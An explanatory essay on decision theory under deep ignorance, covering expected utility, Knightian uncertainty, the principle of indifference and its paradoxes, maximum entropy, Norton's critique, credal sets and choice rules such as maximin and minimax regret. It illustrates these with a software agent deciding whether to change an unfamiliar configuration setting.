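# Acting under deep ignorance and acting on incomplete information: whether they differ in kind, and what follows for AI

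## Risk, partial information, complete ignorance and unknown possibilities

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given goals chooses, or ought to choose, among its options. Much of the field deals with the fact that people, firms and machines have to act before they know everything that bears on the result. How much they know varies. A casino knows the odds on its roulette wheel, and a doctor treating a common illness has case records. Someone facing a technology without precedent may have neither, and may not even be able to list what could go wrong. "Deep ignorance" covers the far end of this range, where an agent has no evidence about which possibility is likelier, or has not thought of some of the important possibilities.

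Two quick arguments lead to opposite conclusions about whether deep ignorance differs from ordinary incomplete information in kind or only in degree. According to the first, we know nothing because we do not know everything, so partial evidence about an uncertain future is no better than none, and any course of action is as defensible as another. According to the second, ignorance poses no special problem because we can always assign a probability and choose in the usual way. Testing either argument requires defining some terms.

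### The decision table and expected utility

An option is something the agent can do. A state is a way the world might be that the agent can't control. An outcome is what results from taking an option in a state. Decision theorists usually set these out in a table, with a row for each option, a column for each state and an outcome in each cell.

The philosopher Hansson (1994), in *Decision Theory*, illustrates the table with the choice whether to carry an umbrella. The states are rain and no rain. Each outcome gets a utility, a number for how good it is. Carrying the umbrella scores 15 in either state (dry clothes, heavy suitcase). Leaving it at home scores 0 in rain and 18 in dry weather.

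To choose, the agent needs some way of weighing the columns, and the standard one is expected utility: the average value of an option's outcomes, each weighted by the probability of its state. If the states have probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ and an option's outcomes in them have utilities u₁, u₂, … uₙ, its expected utility is

p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

and the rule is to take the option with the highest total. Put the chance of rain at 0.1 and leaving the umbrella comes to 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 18 = 16.2, which beats 15. At a chance of 0.5 it comes to only 9, and the umbrella should come along.

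In the formula, "probability" can mean an observed frequency or, as expected utility theorists often intend, a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The utilities must show how far apart the outcomes are, not just rank them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives its own umbrella example, with a 0.6 chance of rain. If "dry but encumbered" scores 5, "wet" 0 and "dry and free" 10, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the same outcomes score 4, 2 and 8, their ranking is unchanged, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. A claim that one outcome is "much worse" than another therefore has to specify how much worse.

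### An agent and an unfamiliar setting

Suppose a software agent finds a configuration setting that it does not recognise, and changing the setting would help with its task. The change is either safe or harmful. The agent can change the setting, leave it alone, or first ask someone who knows.

| Option | Safe to change | Harmful to change |
|---|---|---|
| Change it | +10 | −100 |
| Leave it | 0 | 0 |
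| Ask first | +9 | −1 |

The bottom row assumes that the answer is reliable. Asking lowers the payoff by 1 because it causes delay and takes up somebody's attention. If the answer is "safe", the agent makes the change and gains 9 overall. If it is "harmful", the agent leaves the setting alone and loses only 1.

Write p for the probability that the change is safe. The expected utilities are then:

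- Change: 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100
- Leave: 0
- Ask: 9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1

Asking is better than leaving when 10p − 1 > 0, or p > 0.1. Changing is better than asking when 110p − 100 > 10p − 1, or p > 0.99. So leaving is best below 0.1, asking is best between 0.1 and 0.99, and changing is best above 0.99. At each threshold, the two neighbouring options tie. If there were nobody to ask, the agent should change the setting when p is above 10/11, or about 0.91.

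The middle band is wide because asking lowers the payoff much less than a mistake does. Even an agent that is 95 per cent confident does better to ask (an expected payoff of 8.5) than to go ahead (4.5). If asking lowered the payoff by 20, it would not be the best option at any p.

### From certainty to unawareness

Everything in that calculation hangs on p, and agents differ a great deal in what they have to go on.

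The easiest case is certainty. The agent has trustworthy documentation that the change is safe, so only one column matters and the agent makes the change. The next case is decision under risk, in which every relevant state has a probability. If the agent has a record of 2,000 changes to settings of exactly this type, of which 1,900 did no harm, it can put p at 0.95 and calculate.

In most real decisions, we know less than that. Hansson describes leaving home one morning without an umbrella, not knowing the probability of rain but knowing that it was above 5 per cent and below 99. He had partial information, which is evidence that rules out some probabilities or states but leaves more than one possible. A common way to represent it formally is a credal set, a set of probability distributions in place of a single one. Suppose the software agent has seen a handful of roughly similar settings,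 most of them harmless, and can say only that p lies between 0.3 and 0.95. It has no single probability to put into the formula, but it doesn't need one, because asking is best at every value in the range.

That already counts against "we do not know everything, so we know nothing", but the example is a favorable one. If the evidence had placed p between 0.05 and 0.5, it would have ruled out changing the setting but not settled whether to leave it or ask. The value of evidence depends on where it places p relative to the thresholds, which depend on the payoffs.

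Under complete ignorance the agent can still list the states, but it has no evidence about which is more likely. As far as the agent can tell, p might be anything from 0 to 1. Each of the three options is best for some values of p, so the expected utility formula favours none of them without a further assumption. Some philosophers doubt that complete ignorance ever occurs. Even an agent that meets an unknown setting knows that it is looking at software and that somebody probably put the setting there for a reason.

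In cases of unawareness, some relevant states, outcomes or options are missing from the agent's list, and even a perfectly accurate p would not add them. For example, the change might do no harm today but disable a backup that another team will need next month, which fits neither column as the agent understands them. The agent might also have missed an option, such as saving a copy of the old value and restoring it at the first sign of trouble.

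Zeckhauser, in *New Frontiers Beyond Risk and Uncertainty*, gives the collapse of the Soviet Union as a large-scale example. The United States had thousands of expert advisers but did poorly at identifying this possibility beforehand. Zeckhauser also separates people who never consider that their list of possibilities might be incomplete from people who expect to be surprised without knowing by what. The second group is better off because it can at least prepare for surprise in general.

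Unawareness is easy to confuse with simplification. Every usable decision table groups different possibilities together, so "harmful" covers a corrupted file, a crashed service and many other mishaps. Thoma's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a table for deciding whether to spend a year on a boat, which leaves out money and lists only two states, a seaworthy boat and an unseaworthy one. Thoma reports a test from the philosopher James Joyce, on which a coarse table is acceptable to the extent that the agent has good reason to think a fully detailed one would give the same answer. An agent that simplifies on purpose can apply this test, but an agent that has never thought of the backup has no particular reason to.

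Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of Uncertainty*, rank the first four of these five positions by severity, meaning how hard it is for the agent to reach a judgement, which depends largely on how much relevant information it has. They treat the fifth, not knowing the possible states, as a separate sort of uncertainty, about what could be the case rather than what is the case. Severity and this second sort of uncertainty can vary independently, so it is a little misleading to rank all five positions on one scale. The software agent, for example, might have excellent statistics on the states it has listed and still be missing the one that matters.

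### Where the distinctions come from

The classic source for the distinction between risk and uncertainty is *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, in which the economist Knight (1921) tried to explain why firms earn profits when competition ought to drive prices down to costs. Chance alone cannot be the reason. If a steady and known proportion of a champagne producer's bottles burst, the loss is a fixed cost and goes into the price. Insurance turns fire losses into a fixed cost too, by pooling many buildings. Knight concluded that only hazards nobody can measure can sustain a profit, so he reserved "risk" for measurable hazards and called the rest "uncertainty".

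The split rests on three ways of arriving at a probability. One can calculate it for a perfect die, but for fires one has to count cases. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no adequate class of similar cases to count, and is left with an estimate and some feeling for how good it is.

Knight's detailed argument is more gradual than a difference in kind, although later writers cite Knight for one and the language often supports them. Knight finds every gradation between cases that group neatly and cases that are wholly unique, and says that the extremes probably never occur. People act on "neither entire ignorance nor complete and perfect information, but partial knowledge". Knight also concedes to those who deny a difference in kind that someone who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls, and who has to bet, must in practice act as though the chances were equal.

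In the same year, John Maynard Keynes published *A Treatise on Probability*. In the chapter *The Weight of Arguments*, he separates the probability of a conclusion from the amount of evidence behind it, a distinction the umbrella table cannot show. Probability reflects the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, so a new fact can raise it, lower it or leave it unchanged, but always adds weight. For example, one urn may be known to contain equal numbers of black and white balls, while the proportions in another are unknown. The probability of drawing white may be one half for both, but the first estimate rests on much more evidence. Keynes said he did not know how much importance to attach to this, and much of the disagreement is still about whether weight should affect what an agent does.

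The textbook version comes from *Individual decision making under uncertainty*, a chapter of Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book, which distinguishes three cases. Under certainty, each action leads to a known outcome. Under risk, each possible outcome has a known probability. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are "completely unknown or are not even meaningful". As Hansson points out, these categories are not exhaustive, and many decisions, perhaps most, fall between risk and uncertainty. Anyone who treats the three categories as exhaustive will classify every decision without exact probabilities as one where they are "completely unknown", which is the same reasoning as in the first of the two quick arguments.

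Authors have since filled the gap in different ways, and the same words now stand for different things.

| What the agent has | Luce and Raiffa | Hansson | Bradley and Drechsler | Zeckhauser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk: a probability for every state | risk | risk | mild uncertainty | risk |
| Partial information | no separate name | uncertainty | severe uncertainty, or ambiguity | uncertainty |
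| Complete ignorance | uncertainty | ignorance | ignorance | uncertainty |
| Unawareness | no separate name | unknown possibilities | state space uncertainty | ignorance |

Thoma records another usage, in which "risk" requires objective probabilities and "uncertainty" covers cases where the agent can supply probabilities by its own judgement. The claim that probabilities are no help under uncertainty can therefore be true or false by definition, depending on which usage a writer adopts. Some of the dispute over whether ignorance is special is only a disagreement about terminology.

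### Three questions in one

The second quick argument, however, has serious theory behind it. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that an agent whose preferences among options meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if it assigned a probability to every state and maximised expected utility. Even if the software agent refuses to name a value for p, its behaviour is consistent with one: if it leaves the setting alone, it acts like an agent whose p is at most 0.1, and if it asks, it acts like one whose p is between 0.1 and 0.99.

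Bradley and Drechsler reject the view that a single probability function can capture all uncertainty, which they call the default in statistics, economics and philosophy. They compare two people about to toss a coin. The first has tossed it 1,000 times and is satisfied that it is fair, so can confidently give heads a probability of one half. The second has never seen the coin before and has no idea of its bias. This person might also say one half, but might reasonably decline to single out any number.

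The software agent could have either of the same two histories. In one, it has records of 1,000 comparable settings, of which 500 were safe to change. In the other, it has no records and assigns a probability of 0.5 only because it must assign some probability. In both cases, the expected utilities are −45 for changing the setting, 0 for leaving it and 4 for asking. Whether the two cases differ in kind is three separate questions.

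The first question, about representation, is whether 0.5 correctly describes the second agent's state of mind or whether ignorance needs some other mathematical form. The second is about choice. Maximizing expected utility means asking in both cases, but it is not obvious that an agent with no evidence for its number should follow the same rule as an agent with 1,000 records, particularly when one of the outcomes is −100. The last is about learning. Suppose each agent now sees one more comparable setting, which proves harmful. The proportion of safe cases in the first agent's records falls from 500 in 1,000 to 500 in 1,001, a negligible change. The second agent has no other evidence, and how far its p should move depends on assumptions that the figure of 0.5 does not contain.

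The three questions can have different answers. Someone could hold that a single number is good enough for choosing today and still think that ignorance behaves quite differently once evidence arrives. Someone else could insist on a richer representation and find that, with these payoffs, it still recommends asking. Unawareness makes all three questions harder, because the agent cannot attach a probability, payoff or piece of evidence to a possibility it has not thought of.

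## Whether complete ignorance can be expressed as a probability

Of the two agents with a credence of 0.5, the one without records would usually get that figure from the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when the evidence does not discriminate between them. Keynes named the principle in 1921, in the same treatise that separates probability from weight. In the unfamiliar setting there are two possibilities, safe and harmful, and nothing favours either, so each gets one half. The agent then calculates in the usual way and decides to ask. If this is legitimate, acting under complete ignorance is deciding under risk with equal probabilities, and there is no difference in kind to explain.

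### What the theorems prove

Savage's theorem supports part of this view. It shows that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it had a probability for every state. The theorem's premises concern only preferences. The agent can rank any two options. Its rankings are transitive, so if it prefers asking to leaving and leaving to changing, it prefers asking to changing. Its ranking of two options doesn't depend on states in which both lead to the same outcome. Given these and some more technical conditions, the agent maximises expected utility under exactly one assignment of probabilities, paired with a utility scale.

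Of the theorem's conditions, an ignorant agent has most reason to break the one requiring it to rank any two options. An agent that can't decide whether changing this setting would be better or worse than changing another unfamiliar one isn't obviously irrational, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The theorem also doesn't show that the probability is a belief. The probability is unique only on the assumption that an outcome is worth the same in whichever state it occurs. Suppose one agent has p = 0.5 and the payoffs in the table, so that its expected utilities for changing, leaving and asking are −45, 0 and 4. A second agent has p = 0.8 but cares four times as much about whatever happens in the harmful state, so its payoffs there are −400, 0 and −4. Its expected utilities are −72, 0 and 6.4. These are all 1.6 times the first agent's, so the two agents make the same choices despite having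 quite different credences, and we can't tell from their behaviour alone which agent has which credence.

The theorem gives no reason to favour 0.5 under complete ignorance. An agent with p = 0.02 that leaves every unknown setting alone is as consistent as one with p = 0.995 that changes them all. In *Prior Probabilities*, the physicist Jaynes (1968) criticised Savage's theory for allowing many different priors for the same state of knowledge. (A prior is the set of probabilities an agent holds before seeing the data in question.) He thought two people with the same relevant information ought to assign the same probabilities.

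The statistician Abraham Wald used dominance to reach a similar conclusion in his complete class theorem. The theorem concerns decision procedures, which are rules for turning observations into choices. A procedure is admissible if no other procedure does at least as well in every state and better in some state. Wald proved that, under fairly general conditions, every admissible procedure is one that an expected-utility maximiser with some prior could use, or a limiting case of one. According to Jaynes, Wald had set out to free statistics from the supposed mistakes of Bayes and Laplace, but the mathematics led him back to Bayes' theorem.

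The software agent illustrates the result. Suppose it doesn't know what to do and tosses a coin to decide between changing the setting and leaving it. On average this yields 5 if the change is safe and −50 if it is harmful. Asking yields 9 and −1, which is better in both cases. No value of p makes the coin toss the best policy, because changing and leaving tie only at p = 10/11, and asking beats both there.

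So an agent whose choices fit no prior could do better in some states without doing worse in any. But changing, leaving and asking each fit some prior, so the theorem gives no basis for choosing among them. It also rules out fewer policies as the states are described in more detail. For example, changing every setting whose name starts with a vowel and leaving the rest is the best policy under a prior that associates initial vowels with safety, and dominance can't rule out that prior. Jaynes concluded that, once the payoffs and the data are fixed, the prior is the only rational basis left for choosing among admissible decisions. That makes it more important where the prior comes from, and neither theorem supplies a prior.

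### A number that the agent expects to revise

People who doubt that one number can describe deep ignorance often talk of "Knightian" uncertainty, after Knight. They tend to mean either that the future may bring something nobody had listed as a possibility, or that an agent may be unable to tell by introspection whether its credence is 0.4 or 0.6. A Bayesian, who treats degrees of belief as probabilities and revises them by Bayes' theorem, has an answer to both, even with limited time and imagination.

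An agent can have a credence of 0.5 and also expect new evidence to change it a lot. Suppose the agent without records starts by treating every long-run proportion of safe settings as equally likely. One harmful case then lowers its credence from 1/2 to 1/3, and one safe case raises it to 2/3. Either case would barely change the credence of the agent with 1,000 records. Both agents have the same credence today and would accept the same bets on the next setting, but only the agent without records has much to gain from looking at a few more cases before it commits itself. An agent can also reserve some credence for "something I haven't thought of", and shift its estimate if surprises of that sort usually do harm. An agent that can't tell by introspection exactly what its credence is still has to act, and an imprecise estimate is better than none.

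This seems right as far as it goes. An agent with ordinary probabilities can show much of the behaviour that people associate with deep ignorance, such as delaying, seeking information and being reluctant to bet. But the reply doesn't justify the agent's starting probability. Even an agent that is very unsure of its 0.5 needs a reason to start there rather than at 0.09, and with these payoffs the difference changes what it does.

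### Equal shares of what?

The figure of 0.09 comes from the same principle. The "harmful" column covers many mishaps, and the agent could list ten of them separately, such as a corrupted file, a crashed service or a lost connection. Adding "safe" makes eleven possibilities. The agent has no evidence that favours any of them, so each gets a probability of 1/11, or about 0.09. The table assumes that each kind of harm has the same payoffs as before.

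| How the agent lists the possibilities | Probability of "safe" | Change | Leave | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe; harmful | 1/2 | −45 | 0 | **4** |
| Safe; ten kinds of harm | 1/11 | −90 | **0** | −0.09 |
| A hundred ways to be safe; harmful | 100/101 | **8.91** | 0 | 8.90 |

The setting and the agent's information are the same in every row, but the best option (in bold) goes from asking to leaving to changing. An agent that follows the principle can therefore justify any of the three options by choosing how to describe the case.

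Keynes illustrated the difficulty of expressing complete ignorance as a probability with a book we have not seen, an example Norton retells in *Problems for Probability*. We have no more reason to think that the cover is red than that it isn't, so we give "red" a probability of 1/2. By the same reasoning, we give "black" and "blue" 1/2 each. The probabilities of these three mutually exclusive colours then add up to 3/2, but the total can't exceed 1.

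A natural reply is that we should always use the most detailed list. With two coin tosses, that means counting "one head" as two cases, head then tail and tail then head, which gives it a probability of a half instead of a third. Norton answers that this correction relies on knowing that the tosses are fair and independent. If we know only that two coins are on display, they may belong to a collector who wants visitors to see both sides, which would make one head and one tail the most likely arrangement. Often there is also no most detailed list, because the quantity is continuous.

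The standard illustration is a factory that makes cubes. Suppose we know only that the sides are between 1 and 3 centimetres long. If we spread probability evenly over length, the chance of a side of 2 centimetres or less is 1/2. But we could also describe the cubes by volume, which runs from 1 to 27 cubic centimetres. A side of 2 centimetres or less means a volume of 8 or less, which has a probability of 7/26, or about 0.27, if we spread probability evenly over volume. An even spread over the area of a face, which runs from 1 to 9 square centimetres, gives 3/8. The same event gets three different probabilities, although we were equally ignorant about length, volume and area.

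We can't always choose between descriptions by asking which is more natural. Length does seem more basic than volume, but Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, adapts an example from the mathematician Richard von Mises so that the two descriptions are perfectly alike. A glass holds water and wine, and the ratio of water to wine is somewhere between 1/2 and 2. Spreading probability evenly over that ratio gives a probability of 2/3 that there is more water than wine. But the ratio of wine to water is also between 1/2 and 2, and spreading probability evenly over that ratio gives a probability of 2/3 that there is more wine than water. Swapping the words "water" and "wine" turns either description into the other, so any reason to prefer one is equally a reason to prefer the other. More generally, Norton argues that even if some fact did privilege one description, an agent might be too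 ignorant to know it.

### Maximum entropy

Jaynes spent decades trying to repair the principle rather than abandon it. One of the two repairs is the principle of maximum entropy. The entropy of a set of probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is largest when the probabilities are all equal and zero when one of them is 1. The maximum entropy rule is to choose, from all the assignments that agree with what the agent knows, the one with the highest entropy, so that the agent assumes as little as possible beyond its evidence.

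Suppose that every harmful change causes one, two or three hours of downtime. The agent has lost the detailed logs and knows only that the average was 2.5 hours. Many assignments fit that average. It could put half its credence on two hours and half on three, or a quarter on one hour and three quarters on three. With natural logarithms, the entropies of these are 0.69 and 0.56. The highest possible figure is 0.90, and it belongs to this assignment:

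| Downtime | No information | Average of 2.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.333 | 0.116 |
| 2 hours | 0.333 | 0.268 |
| 3 hours | 0.333 | 0.616 |

Each extra hour is about 2.3 times as probable as the one before. The average alone has moved the agent far from equal probabilities. A weaker constraint would move it less. In an example from crystal physics, Jaynes calculates that a mild constraint on where an impurity sits shifts a predicted chance of reflection from 0.50 to 0.48, while a strong one lowers it to 0.09.

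The method is therefore useful when the agent has partial information of a suitable form. Jaynes requires the information to be "testable", meaning that one can check whether a proposed set of probabilities agrees with it. An average is testable, but the news that Jones was pleased by some suggestion about the quantity is not. For complete ignorance, though, the method adds nothing to the principle of indifference, because equal probabilities have the highest entropy when there is no constraint. An agent that lists ten kinds of harm still gets 1/11 for "safe".

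Critics have also argued that maximum entropy conflicts with ordinary Bayesian learning, and the downtime example shows how. Before it learns the average, the agent has a credence of 1/3 in two hours. An average of 2.5 lowers this to 0.268, and by symmetry so does an average of 1.5. An average of exactly 2 leaves it at 1/3, and no average raises it. The agent can therefore foresee that learning the average will either lower its credence or leave it unchanged. Under conditionalisation, the Bayesian rule that new credences are the old ones conditional on the evidence, the agent's present credence must equal the probability-weighted average of the credences it might hold later, so its credence can fall only if it could also have risen. The agent could meet this condition only if it was certain from the start that the average would be exactly 2, and an agent that claims to be ignorant can hardly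 be certain of that.

Williamson (2009), in *Objective Bayesianism, Bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism*, accepts that the two rules differ and argues that this counts against conditionalisation. His position is consistent, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to treat ignorance as just another probability, because the modest Bayesian who expects to revise a credence of 0.5 relies on conditionalisation to keep present and future credences coherent.

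### Invariance

Maximum entropy gives no unique answer for the cube factory either, because Jaynes concedes that on a continuous scale the result depends on the choice of variable. The other repair is meant to fix this. It starts from the premise that an agent with the same information in two problems should assign the same probabilities in both, so if a change of description turns a problem into an equivalent one, the probabilities must keep their form under that change.

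For a quantity such as length, the relevant change is one of scale. Someone who measures in inches should reason the same way as someone who measures in centimetres, and only a probability density proportional to 1/length achieves this. With that density, the chance of a side of 2 centimetres or less is log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. Volume gives log 8 / log 27, which is also 0.63, and area gives the same answer, so the contradiction disappears. But the new figure matches none of those from the three even spreads, and it depends on our knowing that the sides are at least 1 centimetre long. If they could be any length from zero upwards, the density would add up to infinity and would not be a probability distribution.

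Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, tried the method on a puzzle that Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. If a chord is drawn at random across a circle, how likely is it to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle? Spreading probability evenly over the chord's distance from the centre gives 1/2. Spreading it over the angles at which the chord meets the circumference gives 1/3, and over the position of the chord's midpoint, 1/4. Bertrand thought the question badly posed. Jaynes pointed out that it doesn't specify the circle's size or position, so if it has an answer, the answer can't depend on them. If straws fell on a floor so that their angles were evenly spread for one circle, the angles would not be evenly spread for a smaller circle inside it, which eliminates 1/3. If the straws' midpoints were evenly spread over one circle, they would not be over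 a circle slightly to the side, which eliminates 1/4 and leaves 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague then tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle on the floor, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses fitted the prediction closely.

The result is impressive, and Jaynes was careful about its scope. Having no reason to prefer one event to another does not make the two occur equally often, and a precise enough machine could produce any distribution of chords. However, *Failures and uses of Jaynes' principle of transformation groups* (2015) quotes a passage in which Alon Drory argues that each of Bertrand's three answers follows from the same symmetries of rotation, scale and position. If Drory is right, symmetry alone did not single out 1/2, and the experiment confirmed something about straws that people toss without much skill.

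One of Norton's two further objections concerns the symmetry between units. Someone measuring in minutes and someone measuring in seconds are not in quite the same position, because both know that the first person's figures will be one sixtieth of the second's. Unlike swapping water and wine, changing units leaves a difference between the two people, and Jaynes has to judge that this difference doesn't matter.

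The other objection is more damaging. Each thing we don't know adds a symmetry that our probabilities must respect, and with enough ignorance these symmetries contradict one another. Suppose we know only that a quantity x lies between 0 and 1. We could describe it instead by 1 − x, or by 1 − √(2x − x²). Both also run from 0 to 1, and applying either twice brings back x, so by Norton's criterion each new description is perfectly symmetric with the old one. Under the first symmetry, x is as likely to be below 0.5 as above it, and under the second, x is as likely to be below 0.5 as above 0.134. Both can hold only if there is no probability between 0.134 and 0.5. Starting from 0.2 instead of 0.5 rules out any probability between 0.4 and 0.8 in the same way, and other starting points rule out the rest of the range, so no probability distribution satisfies both symmetries.

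Jaynes had anticipated this in the wine and water problem, and suggested that such problems may be overdetermined because they leave so much unspecified that no solution can satisfy every symmetry. According to Norton, Jaynes does not repeat this admission in his final book, where he instead dismisses "complete initial ignorance" as too vague to define a mathematical problem. Either way, the method works best for an agent that knows enough to say which changes of description matter, and such an agent is not completely ignorant.

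### Norton's argument

Most writers blame these paradoxes on the principle of indifference. Norton thinks they are wrong, because Keynes's principle combines two claims. One is that if you have no reason to prefer one possibility to another, you should treat them alike. The other is that treating possibilities alike means giving them equal probabilities. Norton keeps the first claim, which is hard to dispute, and drops the second.

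This leaves a way of comparing degrees of belief, which need not be numbers. Some claims are certain, some are certainly false, and a claim never has less support than a claim that entails it. Norton then gives two arguments that, under complete ignorance, every claim that might be either true or false has the same value, called I.

The first route uses another of Keynes's examples. A man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we have no idea which, so each gets the same value. If we merge the last two, he comes from either France or the British Isles, and we again have no idea which, so these two also get the same value. France is the same option on both lists, so its value must be the same each time, and "Great Britain" and "Great Britain or Ireland" must therefore have the same value. This reasoning produces the paradoxes, but it is harmless if the value of a merged option need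 not be the sum of the values of its parts.

The second route is stronger by Norton's own standard because it uses only perfectly symmetric descriptions. Suppose we are about to receive a message written with one of two code books. Code 6 means "sea" in the first book and "not sea" in the second. Since we have no idea what is true, learning that the second book is in use should not change how much we believe message 6. "Sea" and "not sea" must therefore have the same value. The same holds for every other claim and its negation, and the rule about entailment then implies that all these pairs share a single value.

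No probability can behave like this. Let A and B be two mutually exclusive possibilities, with at least one more besides them. Probabilities of exclusive claims add, so

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) requires I = I + I, which makes I equal to 0.

P(A) + P(not A) = 1 requires I + I = 1, which makes I equal to 1/2.

The proof needs at least three possible states, because with only two, assigning each a probability of one half meets all of Norton's conditions. This explains why 0.5 seemed natural for a setting that is either safe or harmful, and why the problem arose when the agent divided "harmful" into kinds.

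A low probability also can't show whether we are ignorant about a claim or have strong evidence against it. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, considers the claim that *The Tempest* has exactly 16,633 words. If 20,000 different lengths are plausible, indifference gives the claim a probability of 1/20,000. We might give a similar probability to the claim that Shakespeare wrote the screenplay of a film from 1956. Yet only the second claim would astonish us if it turned out to be true, because we have excellent evidence against it and no idea about the first.

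### Replies to Norton

One reply is to accept that ignorance should respect symmetries in the evidence but deny that Norton has found a way around the paradox. This reply relies on evidential symmetry, which holds between two claims when the evidence supports neither more than the other. Roger White defended the importance of such symmetries, and Filomeno's *Suspension of judgment, non-additivity, and additivity of possibilities* cites him for the view that ignorance itself constrains what our credences should be.

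We can state the reply in terms of the software agent without mentioning probabilities. Suppose "safe" and "harmful" are evidentially symmetric, meaning that the evidence favours neither. Suppose "safe" and "it will corrupt a file" are symmetric for the same reason. Then "harmful" has no more support than "it will corrupt a file", even though corrupting a file is only one of ten ways to do harm and the agent regards the other nine as real possibilities. Someone who finds this absurd will conclude that one of the two judgements of symmetry was mistaken. If so, giving up probability doesn't help, because the mistake was made before any probabilities were assigned.

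Norton accepts the conclusion that the critic finds absurd. Under the rule about entailment, "harmful" can't have *less* support than "it will corrupt a file", but the two can have equal support. The dispute is therefore over whether a broader claim must have strictly more support whenever the extra possibilities are live. An agent ought to prefer a bet on "harmful" to a bet on file corruption, because it pays in every case in which the other does and in nine more. This seems to favour the critic, but the preference follows from dominance alone and would hold whatever degrees of belief the agent had, so it doesn't show that "harmful" has more support.

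Filomeno seeks a position between the two sides. In one example, an adventurer knows only that one of ten chests holds treasure. One path leads to two of the chests and the other to eight, and the adventurer cannot turn back after choosing. Filomeno agrees with Norton that the adventurer should not assign a probability of 0.1 to each chest, but holds that it is still rational to be more confident in the path with eight chests. This ranks the paths without assigning numbers. Filomeno shows that getting from this ranking to equal probabilities requires further assumptions, which someone who suspends judgement need not accept.

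The verdict about the paths is appealing, but it goes further than the argument from dominance. The eight chests don't include the other two, so the only reason to favor the longer list is that it is longer. Anybody would count chests the same way because they are separate objects, but kinds of harm can be divided in different ways, so an agent that counts them again faces the problem of how to divide them. Filomeno does limit the norm to cases where the agent knows what the possibilities are.

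Benétreau-Dupin is more conciliatory, and agrees with Norton that no single probability distribution represents ignorance, but argues that a credal set, which is a set of distributions, can do most of what Norton wants. The extreme case is the vacuous credal set, which contains every distribution. Suppose a change might be safe, mildly harmful or severely harmful. In the vacuous set, the probabilities of "safe", "not safe" and "safe or mildly harmful" each range from 0 to 1. The set therefore treats a claim, its negation and a disjunction alike, as Norton requires, while each distribution in it still obeys the ordinary rules of probability.

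The vacuous set contains distributions so dogmatic that hardly any amount of evidence would move them, so the range stays at 0 to 1 whatever the agent observes. To allow for learning, Benétreau-Dupin prefers smaller sets. One such set has three distributions over three possibilities, each giving 0.9 to a different possibility and 0.05 to each of the other two. This set favors no possibility over the others. But the probability of any one possibility ranges from 0.05 to 0.9, and that of any two together from 0.1 to 0.95, so the set no longer matches Norton's criteria exactly. Benétreau-Dupin drops the requirement that a single representation serve for every claim about which we are ignorant, and argues that Norton has no compelling reason to insist on it.

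Benétreau-Dupin also reports Norton's objection that a credal set misdescribes ignorance, because ignorance means having no belief rather than every possible belief at once. The reply is that the agent believes only what all the distributions in the set have in common, which is next to nothing in the vacuous case. This reply seems fair. Credal sets also have a real advantage in learning, since it is unclear how Norton's ignorance value, I, should change when evidence arrives.

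Neither representation determines what the software agent should do today. The agent cannot calculate an expected utility from the value I. The vacuous credal set leaves every value of p open, and none of the agent's three options dominates another.

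## Rules for choosing without any probabilities

An agent that declines to put a probability on "safe" still has to decide what to do about the setting. Decision theorists have devised rules for this situation that use only the payoffs in the table. Four are standard, and they lead to different choices.

### Four rules and one setting

Maximin, the most cautious of the four rules, comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. The agent compares the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is best. At worst, changing the setting yields −100, asking yields −1, and leaving it alone yields 0, so a maximin agent leaves it alone.

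Under the Laplace rule, the agent gives every state the same probability and maximises expected utility. The rule is named after the French mathematician who proposed the principle of indifference in 1774, before Keynes gave the principle its name. With two states, the agent asks, because asking has an expected utility of 4, compared with 0 for leaving and −45 for changing. Writers on the subject group the rule with those that use no probabilities because its probabilities come from the number of states listed, not from evidence.

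Under minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951, the agent picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a state is the best payoff available in that state minus the option's own payoff. If the setting is safe, the best available payoff is 10 and leaving it yields 0, so leaving it has a regret of 10.

| Option | Regret if safe | Regret if harmful | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
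| Change it | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Leave it | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Ask first | 1 | 1 | **1** |

Asking is never the best option with hindsight, but it is never far from the best, and a minimax-regret agent asks.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise between hope and caution, also in 1951. Pettigrew (2020), in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, gives the history. The agent chooses a number α between 0 and 1 and scores each option by

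α × (best outcome) + (1 − α) × (worst outcome).

With α at 0, this rule is maximin, and with α at 1, the agent considers only the best outcomes. The scores are 110α − 100 for changing the setting, 0 for leaving it alone and 10α − 1 for asking. So the agent leaves the setting alone if α is below 0.1, asks if α is between 0.1 and 0.99, and makes the change if α is above 0.99. An agent unsure of its own α can work it out from a simpler choice. If it is indifferent between a guaranteed 3 and an option that yields either 10 or 0, its α is 0.3, and it should ask.

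Those thresholds are the same as the ones for p, the probability that the change is safe, because no option in the table does worse in the safe state than in the harmful one. Each option's best outcome is therefore in the "safe" column, and α multiplies the same numbers that p did. Now suppose the agent could also lock the setting, which yields −1 if the setting is safe (someone loses a useful change) and 9 if it is harmful (someone avoids an accident). Locking has the same best and worst outcomes as asking, so the two tie at every α. But an agent with a credence of 0.9 in "safe" would much rather ask, since asking has an expected value of 8 and locking has an expected value of 0. So α measures optimism rather than credence, because it applies to whichever state is better for each option.

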